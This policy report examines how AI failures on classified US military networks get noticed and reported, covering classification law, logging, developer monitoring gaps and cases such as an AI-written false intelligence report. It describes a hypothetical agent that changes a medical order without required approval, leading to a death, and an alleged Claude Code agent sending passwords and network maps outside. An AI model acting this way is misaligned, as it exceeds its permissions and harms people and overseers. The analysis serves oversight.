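# Reporting AI safety incidents that occur in classified deployments

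## Classified AI deployments and who is involved when one fails

In a classified deployment, government users use an AI model on a computer system that the government has approved for classified information. The US military has used commercial language models this way since 2024, and in 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies to put more of them on its secret networks. Over roughly the same years, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws requiring companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, to report certain dangerous failures to a public authority. Several of those companies have also publicly committed to some disclosure of their own. This reporting depends on someone being free to describe what went wrong. When a model fails on a secret network, the description may itself be secret, and the person who holds it may commit a crime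 by sharing it.

"Incident" here means a failure or misuse of a model that causes harm or shows a serious risk of harm. The statutes' definitions are narrower.

### The secrecy system in brief

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The Pentagon's SIPRNet network carries information up to Secret, and its JWICS network carries Top Secret material. Both are air-gapped, or isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. For cloud computing, the Defense Department uses a separate scale of "impact levels". Level 6 holds information up to Secret, and Level 7 holds more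 tightly restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) names these two environments.

A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see information up to a given level. Employees of private companies can hold one, but they cannot apply for one themselves because the government has to want their work. An AI developer that sells to the military will therefore have some cleared employees and many others who know the model just as well but are not allowed to see any classified information about its use.

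Under the need-to-know rule, people with a security clearance may read classified material only if they also need it for an authorised task. An engineer who maintains a model might therefore be allowed to see the error messages from a classified system but not the casualty report that explains why those errors matter.

Before a contractor can handle classified information, the government must grant the firm itself a facility clearance, in addition to clearing the people who will do the work. If the firm keeps classified material on its own premises, it also needs rooms and computers that meet government security standards. People generally have to leave their phones outside the most restricted of these rooms. An engineer who reads a log there cannot take a copy back to her ordinary desk or paste a line of it into the company's bug tracker.

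Controlled unclassified information sits below the classified levels, but the government still restricts its release. In October 2026 WIRED reported, according to IBTimes UK, that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system holding such information on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The agent allegedly ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. Commenting on the case, Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, said that details that seem unclassified individually can reveal something classified when combined. The same problem makes it hard to write an unclassified account of a classified failure.

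### Which models run on the classified networks

From 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the main AI model in classified deployments. Fortune (2026) reports that, under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted it. A contractor like Palantir, which builds the model into the software that an agency uses, is called an integrator and stands between the developer and the user.

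Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to find and arrange satellite imagery and drone footage, and the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to a BBC report of October 2026 (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

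The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to phase it out. The same evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy his company's models on the classified network (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). In late April Google agreed to a deal for "any lawful government purpose", joining OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which already had agreements for classified use (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

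On 1 May the department announced a longer list. Its release, War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's report lists only seven, omitting Oracle. It is hard to tell from the list what is running, because the release does not match companies to models or tasks, and several of the eight are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models. SpaceX is presumably included for Grok, which most reports still attribute to xAI.

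There is less evidence of actual use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The BBC's sources also said some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. For Google, the public record shows little more than permission. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Gemini "can now be used for classified settings". As of late 2026, OpenAI and xAI are therefore the developers with the clearest public evidence of models in use inside a classified platform, with Palantir as the integrator.

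Accounts differ on when the department stopped using Claude. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the start of October, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic products, and a spokesperson confirmed this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove a model once other software depends on it. The conflicting accounts matter for incident reporting because, if something had gone wrong in Maven in September, an investigator might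 first have had to establish whose model was involved.

Anthropic's legal challenges to two separate designations have changed little since October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California federal court threw out one in August as retaliation for the company's public statements, while the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*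 (2026).

Two days later, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain work, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves open other uses.

### Who holds the facts, and who might want them

After a failure, up to four parties may hold relevant facts. The user is the analyst, supply clerk or contractor who gave the model its task. Users are closest to the consequences, but they may be unable to tell a model's error from bad data or a fault in the surrounding software. The agency controls the classified system and can in principle connect a strange log entry with an injury hundreds of miles away. The integrator knows which tools and permissions its software gave the model. The developer knows the model itself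 and may recognise a behaviour it has seen in testing or with other customers. The developer's contract determines how much it sees of a classified deployment, though OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it keeps cleared personnel "in the loop".

Of the four, the agency is best placed to assemble the whole story, but it may not have the staff to do so. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon went from one frontier supplier on its highest-classification networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. Its AI strategy of January 2026 also requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum signed in June calls for reliable and controllable AI, but by their account it neither names an office responsible for that nor directs money to it. If they are right, more faults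 will be discovered in use than would be with slower testing, and no particular office will be responsible for collecting them.

A report of the failure could go to four audiences: a regulator, Congress, other developers and the public. A regulator, such as a state office that receives reports under one of the new laws, wants to know whether a dangerous behaviour could recur, but its staff may not have security clearances. Congress oversees the agency and funds the deployment. Its members can see classified information because of their office, and its committees employ cleared staff. Other developers' models may fail in the same way, and the Pentagon now deliberately runs several models side by side. But these developers also compete with the company whose model failed. The public includes the families of anyone harmed and the developer's ordinary customers. For example, a hospital that manages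 its supplies with a version of the same model would have good reason to ask what happened on the military network.

### A medical order and a death

A hypothetical case shows how these parties' roles differ. A frontier model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself through software tools, on a Secret-level military logistics network. It runs inside an integrator's software, which gives it access to stock records, flight schedules and orders. Its instructions allow it to correct routine orders and draft transport requests, but not to change a medical order without a supply officer's approval. The model finds two loads booked into the same refrigerated space on a flight. Without asking anyone, it moves one of them, a shipment of blood plasma for a forward clinic, to a flight four days later. The clinic runs out of plasma and a wounded service member dies.

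The developer's cleared engineer, called in about an unrelated error, sees the part of the log that shows the instruction, the conflict between the two loads and the model's change. She cannot see the clinic's location, and nobody tells her about the death. The supply officer knows that the plasma went on a later flight and assumes that a colleague moved it. The medical command has recorded a death and a shortage. The integrator has the complete list of the model's actions but has had no reason to look at it.

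Some of these facts are obviously sensitive, such as where the clinic is and when the flights leave. The statement that a model changed a record it was instructed to leave alone is less obviously secret. But the evidence for it is on a Secret system, and the engineer cannot decide for herself that the statement is harmless.

An agent with the power to alter orders on a Secret network is a short step beyond what the public record documents. The best public indication of current practice is GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for everyday work. The department claimed in its May release that personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in five months. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that military logisticians could use the platform's version of ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. However,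 that version is approved only for controlled unclassified information, and one official complained to Vincent in September of being unable to build agents on the platform at all.

Two variants of the case separate questions that are combined when someone dies. In the near miss, a clerk at the clinic notices that the plasma is missing from the manifest and has it put back on the original flight, so nobody is hurt. The model did exactly what it did in the original case, and an engineer would learn just as much from the log, but any reporting duty that depends on death or injury may no longer apply.

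In a forbidden use, an authorised user gives the model a task that the developer's policy rules out, and the model complies without malfunctioning. OpenAI, for example, says its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an officer had the model decide, with no human review, which of the wounded get places on evacuation flights, the developer would call that a serious breach. But the agency might regard it as a lawful use of software it has paid for, and so see nothing to report.

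The supply officer, the agency, the integrator and the engineer each have information that a regulator, a congressional committee, a rival developer or the dead soldier's family would want. Whom is each of them required to tell, allowed to tell, and forbidden by law to tell?

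## How a failure is noticed, and what the developer can see

The reporting deadlines in the state laws start only when the developer discovers a failure. With ordinary commercial customers, the developer has several ways to discover one. Customers' prompts usually pass through servers the developer runs, where automated classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) can scan them. Staff can examine a suspicious account, compare it with others and close it. If a customer complains about a strange answer, an engineer can look up what the model received and wrote.

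Most of this stops working on a classified network. The agency or its contractors run a copy of the model on computers that aren't connected to the developer's. A classifier can run there too if someone installs it alongside the model, but its alerts stay on the classified network until an authorized person transfers them out.

### What the logs contain and who holds them

Most computer systems keep a security log of who signed in, when, and which records changed. In the plasma case, that log might record only that the integrator's software moved a shipment at a certain time, because the model acts through the software. To reconstruct what the model did, an investigator would also need the model's prompt, answer, version and settings, each tool it used, and any documents the software fetched for it. Without those documents, she could not tell whether the model had misread a booking or the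 booking itself was wrong.

These records can end up in several places. In an arrangement like the one that put Claude on Palantir's platform, the integrator's software handles the tools and fetched documents, a cloud service runs the model, and the consequences appear in the agency's databases. The agency controls the network and decides who may see the records. If one of the three systems deletes its records after thirty days and nobody asks for them until day sixty, the records in the other two may not be enough to reconstruct the failure.

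Someone also has to suspect a problem before opening a log, and some failures are much easier to spot than others. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic heard about the refusals and worked with its partners to fix them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which threw out one of the Pentagon's designations of the company. Users notice a refusal at once because they get no answer. They are much less likely to notice a wrong answer that reads well, or an agent's change to a record nobody is watching.

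### Who runs the safeguards

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put an unusual amount of detail about monitoring on the public record. The government had accused the company of keeping a back door into its models, so the company had to explain what it could and could not access.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version the department has used since March 2025, has a more limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see these scores, which may identify suspicious prompts on a classified network. Presumably the government or one of its contractors can see them.

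Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit", and the company has no technical means of enforcing them. The department's own security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but the clearance did not entitle the company to any particular log.

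The company has just as little control over the model after delivery. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud providers then test without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company made the same argument to the federal appeals court in Washington, saying it had no "kill switch".

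These claims helped Anthropic's case, since a company without access can hardly sabotage an operation. But the government had a strong reason to contest them, and the California court found that it had offered no evidence against them. The appeals court later gave more weight to the possibility that Anthropic could send updates. That possibility makes little difference to monitoring, because sending an update into the classified network doesn't bring any prompts out.

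Anthropic therefore depends on its customers to tell it about a failure. It told the California court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from the government. Anthropic cannot tell whether nothing serious had gone wrong, or whether users did not recognise failures or had no reason to report them to a company they never dealt with directly.

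The developer can ask, but asking has risks. In the memorandum that justified the supply chain designation, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor about one operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or thought the task was wrong. Neither side disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the department that the company had no objection. A developer that suspected a malfunction would also start by asking the integrator, and other developers have now seen how the Pentagon responded to the Anthropic executive's comment.

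Michael also objected to an idea that would have given Anthropic advance notice of some sensitive uses. By his account, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. The memorandum described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, the episode suggests that the department may see a developer's request for real-time information as an attempt to gain a veto.

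OpenAI describes a very different arrangement. It says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and runs and updates the classifiers itself. It supplies the model only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as computers aboard a drone. Cleared OpenAI engineers are to work alongside the government's users, and cleared safety researchers are also to be involved. The company says all this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI has two things Anthropic did not have, a monitor it controls and employees who are allowed to read the results.

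This account deserves more caution than the evidence in the Anthropic case. OpenAI published it on 28 February, the day after announcing the deal, while defending the deal's terms as stricter than Anthropic's. Much of it describes what the company would do, and no opponent had a chance to challenge it in court. The contract clauses that OpenAI quotes cover permitted and forbidden uses, but they don't specify who keeps the logs, whether OpenAI's staff may read every prompt or only those that a classifier flags, or whether the agency must tell the company about a failure. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

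The phrase "in the loop" is also vague. A cleared engineer could be in the loop without learning which mission the model's outputs belong to. She might recognise a fault and even work around it inside the network, for example by changing the model's instructions. But a lasting repair could require retraining, which her uncleared colleagues would do on the company's own computers. They would need at least a description of the fault, and she would have to get permission to take that description out of the network.

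Google's and xAI's terms on permitted use reveal little about monitoring. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, so other suppliers have probably accepted wording like Google's. Such a clause settles what the government may do with a model, but Google could accept it whether it reads every prompt that a classifier flags or sees no prompts at all.

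### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a failure that nearly caused an armed confrontation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

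Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings on how an analyst at Special Operations Command produced the intelligence report. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out.

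The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it, but the finished report looked like any other, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out. Commanders treated it as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They worked out that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

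Officials found the error in the chatbot's answer by going back to the evidence for an alarming claim, shortly before they would have acted on it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a log, a classifier or a warning from the developer exposed the error. A misuse classifier would probably not have flagged the question, because asking about a cargo manifest is ordinary work for an intelligence analyst.

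A false claim about something less alarming than nuclear components might never have had that second look. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. They also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single set of standards for checking the results, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Without common checks, it is hard to see how anyone could count the errors. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel generated tens of millions of prompts in five months on GenAI.mil alone. If one prompt in a million put a false statement into an official document, there would be dozens of such statements.

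CNN could not find out which AI tool the analyst had used, or whether it was commercial or built for the government, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil as a possibility but does not confirm it. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is approved only for controlled unclassified information, so secret signals intelligence would be unlikely to appear there. Even a government tool might have run on a commercial model, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

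How much the developer could have known depends on which tool the analyst used. If it was a licensed model on a classified network, the developer may have had no more access to the query than Anthropic has to the department's prompts. If it was an ordinary commercial account, which is conceivable given the allegations about a contractor's use of Claude Code, the query and the answer would have passed through the developer's own servers. The developer might then have had the evidence it needed to diagnose the error, along with secret intelligence it had no right to hold.

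There is no public evidence that anyone told the developer. If nobody did, its engineers may have learned of the case from the news in September without knowing that the model was theirs. Facts that would help explain the error are also missing. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. TechRadar points out that it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake.

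The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports", alleged operational planning or ongoing military assessments, citing operational security and department policy. The official added that the department remained committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence. The no-comment policy would cover almost any AI error that affected an operation, even if the details of the error were not sensitive. The public learned of this error months later because people with knowledge of it spoke anonymously to reporters.

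### Claude, Maven and the strikes on Iran

In the ship case, officials could trace a single false claim to a single analyst. The role of AI in choosing targets in Iran is much harder to trace. Kane and Chaudhry's figure of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is good evidence that Claude helped to produce target lists, but it does not establish that Claude caused any particular strike to kill the wrong people. Readers cannot tell from the figure how many of the targets the military struck, how many a person corrected or rejected, or whether Claude or some other part of Maven first put a given building on the list.

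Maven existed before it had language models, and it also contains other kinds of AI. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that it began with computer vision, software that identifies objects in images. A language model that receives data from such software may be working with data that already contains errors.

Suppose that a vision model labels a building as a vehicle depot. A database lists the same building as a military site, although the army left it years ago. The language model ranks the building highly because the two sources agree. The integrator's software displays the ranking but not the age of the database entry, and an officer approves the strike. The building is full of civilians. A better language model might have prevented the strike by flagging the old entry, but so might a better database, a better display or an officer with more time.

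Investigators could test the language model's part in the decision by giving the same model the same inputs and checking whether it still ranked the building highly. Then they would correct the old database entry and repeat the test. If the building dropped down the list, they would know that the ranking had depended on the bad data. They could also give the original inputs to a different model. If it made the same mistake, the cause would be less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

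A deployed Claude model does not change, so investigators could run a test like this even months later. They would need the exact inputs and a copy of the old model, and they would have to run the test many times because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The department spent much of 2026 replacing Claude in Maven, and if it kept neither the inputs nor the model, the test would be impossible.

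A rerun cannot show what the officer would have done without the ranking. The ranking matters a great deal if she usually accepts what the software proposes, but it may matter very little if she checks each target against separate evidence. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and although many people presumably shared the work, an approval at that pace is weak evidence that someone checked the facts. The Daily Beast reports that Cohen, one of the two CNN reporters, said a source had told him the military was using AI more in targeting without real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly-fire deaths.

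These uncertainties let each party blame another. A developer can blame the data, an integrator the model, and an agency the person who approved the strike. The agency is in the strongest position because it controls access to the records that would settle the dispute. Even with those records, an engineer may be able to determine what the model did long before anyone knows what harm it caused.

### What the developer knows on day one

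In the plasma case, the developer knows about the failure on day one only because its cleared engineer happened to be investigating an unrelated error. She can tell that the model broke its instructions, but nobody has told her about the death, so she doesn't know whether the model caused harm.

Without her, the developer would probably not learn of the error. Under Anthropic's terms, neither the prompt nor its risk score would reach the company. Under OpenAI's terms, the company would have a classifier running, but someone had asked the model to do routine logistics work, which would not trigger a classifier that looks for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A monitor that compares every change the model makes with the approvals on file could catch the error. The developer could not build it alone, because it would need access to the integrator's ordering system as well as the model's output.

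The agency already has most of the facts, but they are in separate places. The medical command and the supply officer may connect the death with the later flight when someone asks why the plasma was late. Even then, if the software made the change under a staff account, the log could appear to confirm the supply officer's assumption that a colleague moved the shipment. Someone would have to check the integrator's record of the model's actions to discover that the software moved it.

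In the near miss, that inquiry may never begin, because the clerk who has the plasma put back has no reason to ask who moved it. The developer then loses the chance to learn about the fault before it kills someone, even though the integrator's log contains the evidence.

Monitoring has the best chance of catching the forbidden use, because a request to choose which of the wounded get places on a flight is an obvious warning sign. A monitor like Claude Gov's could give the prompt a high score, though the developer would not see the score. OpenAI's classifier might flag the request to OpenAI's own staff. But the developer's policy forbids decisions that no human reviews, and any review happens after the model has answered. An officer who intended to check every name could type the same prompt. The developer would have to find out whether anyone reviewed the answer to know whether the use was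 forbidden.

In the original case, the engineer has enough information to warn her company that its model ignored an approval rule. Customers outside the military may be running a version with the same fault. Her managers and most of the safety team cannot open the log, so they will know only what she is legally allowed to tell them.

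## What classification rules let a developer share

Before the engineer in the plasma case tells an uncleared colleague that the model ignored an approval rule, she has to work out whether that statement is classified. Even if it isn't, her company's contract may forbid her from telling anyone outside the company.

### Who may classify, and what qualifies

*Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions that must be met before information is first classified. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. The subject must fall within one of eight categories. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. The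 order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government.

The President, the Vice President and agency heads have original classification authority, the power to classify information for the first time, along with officials who have received it in writing. Nobody at a developer or an integrator can have it. If a contractor's employee produces something she thinks needs classifying, she has to protect it and send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

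The category of military plans, weapons systems and operations would cover the flight times and the clinic's location in the plasma case. Another category covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" and of installations, infrastructure and plans that relate to national security. A tendency to ignore approval rules is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word, as is almost any other defect in a model that the military uses.

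The damage condition is stricter. An official could explain that an enemy who knew about the flaw might create conflicting bookings on purpose, so that the model would rearrange medical cargo. It would be harder to describe the damage from disclosing a flaw that the developer has already repaired, or from saying only that a language model sometimes ignores an instruction, which most users have noticed. The order also forbids classification where there is "significant doubt about the need" for it, but this provision creates no right that a court can enforce, so a developer can do little more than raise it with the agency.

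### How an engineer's own notes become classified

Most classified documents skip that process and take their classification from material that was already classified, which is called derivative classification. In the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the industrial security rule, requires contractors' employees who incorporate, paraphrase or restate classified information, or generate it "in new form", to mark the new text to match the source. If the engineer returns to her desk and writes from memory that the agent rebooked a clinic's plasma, her note may be just as classified as the log, because rewording classified facts does not declassify them.

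She would identify those facts by checking the markings on the log and the security classification guide, which lists what an agency has classified about a programme and at what level. Her company should also have a contract security classification specification, which must identify the specific classified elements of the work. The contracting agency has final authority over both documents. The company may offer advice, and the rule encourages users of a guide to notify its author when it needs changing.

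A guide for a logistics network probably covers flight schedules, stock levels and the location of units. If officials wrote it before anyone ran AI agents on the network, it may not cover a model's behaviour. The engineer would then have to decide whether an entry such as "system vulnerabilities" includes a model that ignores an approval rule. She would have reason to read the entry cautiously, because she could lose her clearance for sharing too much and would face no penalty for sharing too little.

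Storing information on a classified network does not by itself make it classified. The industrial security rule gives the example of an email on a classified system with a classified attachment. If the body contains nothing classified, the email is not a derivatively classified document, although its overall marking has to match the attachment. Similarly, a log on a Secret network can contain an unclassified sentence, but the engineer still needs someone to confirm that the sentence is unclassified before she takes it off the network.

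The agency can make sharing much easier. Obama's order requires anyone who writes a classified document to mark which portions are classified and which are not. Where practicable, the writer should also put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum, or prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. If the agency's account of the plasma failure contained a paragraph, marked unclassified, stating that the model changed a record contrary to its instructions, the engineer could repeat that paragraph to her uncleared colleagues with little fear of prosecution.

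### Hiding errors, and challenging a classification

An agency may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials therefore cannot classify the plasma failure to keep the department from looking careless, or to keep the developer's rivals from using it in a sales pitch.

The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the reason for classifying, and embarrassing information can also be dangerous to disclose. The false report about the Chinese ship was humiliating, but a full account would also reveal what signals intelligence the analyst had and how quickly the military could organise a boarding. An official who cared only about the humiliation could give those security reasons instead, and would probably believe them. Under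 the order, people who wrongly classify or disclose information can face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal. But only disclosure can also lead to prison under the secrecy statutes, so officials and contractors have good reason to err towards secrecy.

Anyone with authorised access who believes in good faith that a classification is wrong may challenge it, and agencies must protect challengers from retribution. A contractor first asks the contracting agency for a remedy. If that fails, the contractor submits a written challenge that identifies the information, explains what is wrong and recommends a correction. After 60 days without a written answer, it asks for help from the cognizant security agency, the federal body that supervises its security arrangements. After 120 days without a response, the contractor may appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel.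 Throughout, it must protect the information at the existing or proposed level, whichever is higher.

In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO, and more than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. That total includes requests from the public to declassify old documents as well as challenges by people with clearances. Under new procedures, the panel will vote on whether to send cases that have no agency decision back to the agencies. A developer that appealed because its agency never answered could end up waiting for the same agency again.

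A successful appeal could still be valuable, because the panel's declassification rulings bind the whole government and only the President can overturn them. Agencies must also include them in their classification guides. A ruling that general defects in commercial models are unclassified could therefore help every developer with models on classified networks. The ruling would come too late for the incident that prompted it, since a challenge takes months and the state laws give developers only days to report.

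### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

A pilot programme could change how the Defense Department makes classification decisions. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment, an AI-backed Air Force system, within six months. If the pilot works, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

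Under the executive order, an original classification authority must be an individual whom the President or another official has authorised in writing, so software cannot be one. ISOO (2026) issued guidance in March on how agencies should handle classified information with AI tools, but an ISOO notice cannot amend a presidential order. For now, a person has to make each original classification decision, though the system may recommend one.

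An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials with classification authority, outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. If the system consistently recommends labeling accounts of model failures as vulnerabilities, a busy official may approve the label without considering whether disclosure would do any damage. But a good system could prevent two offices from giving a developer opposite answers about the same flaw. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Lawrence that automation could help with misclassification but might also produce errors faster.

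The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the system would use. If one of them comes from a developer that also supplies the classified networks, the model could help determine whether accounts of its own failures are classified.

### What the company and the engineer have promised

The need-to-know rule also applies inside the company. Under eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, the engineer may share classified information with cleared colleagues only if they need it for work essential to a classified contract. Whether OpenAI can keep its promise to involve cleared safety researchers may therefore depend on whether the contract gives them a role in that work.

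Outside the company, the limits are much stricter:

- The developer may share classified information with the integrator when this furthers the contract, though the contract may require the agency's permission.
- It may not give one agency's classified information to another federal agency without specific authorisation from the agency that controls it.
- It may not disclose it to foreign persons unless the contract provides for this and the responsible agency agrees in writing. This could exclude many of the people who built the model.
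- It may not give it to a court, or to a lawyer whom it has hired solely for a lawsuit, without the government's approval. If a state sued the developer for failing to report the plasma incident, the developer might be unable to show its own lawyer the log.

The developer may never disclose classified information to the public, and it needs a review before it publishes unclassified information about a classified contract. Unless the agency specifically prohibits it, the developer may disclose without review that it has the contract, the contract's general subject if that is unclassified, the type of contract and usually its total value.

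When classified information leaks to the press, contractors must keep protecting it until the contracting agency tells them otherwise. If the developer of the chatbot in the ship case knew from classified records that the model was its own, it was not free to confirm this just because CNN had run the story.

Many defence contracts contain a broader restriction. DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), a clause in the Pentagon's procurement rules, bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related programme, to "anyone outside the Contractor's organization". That wording covers state regulators as well as newspapers. The contractor can release information only if the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, approves in writing, if the information is already in the public domain, or if it comes from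 work that the contracting officer has formally designated as fundamental research. A live deployment would not be fundamental research.

A request for approval has to reach the contracting officer at least ten business days before the proposed release, but the clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer. A subcontractor has to send its request through the prime contractor, so a developer working under Palantir might have to explain its model's failure to Palantir before it could ask the government for permission.

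The department kept the clause when it rewrote its procurement rules in 2026. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* requires officials to include it when a contractor will have access to, or generate, unclassified information that may be too sensitive for public release. A classified AI deployment almost certainly fits that description. However, the department also buys technology through "other transaction" agreements, which these rules do not automatically cover. The developers' full agreements are not public, and some may omit the clause or replace it with something stricter.

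Before the engineer could see classified information, she had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, normally Standard Form 312. A government pamphlet republished by The Black Vault, a website that collects official documents, describes the form as a contract in which she agrees never to disclose classified information to an unauthorised person. Her obligation continues after she changes jobs. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an authorised official before disclosing it.

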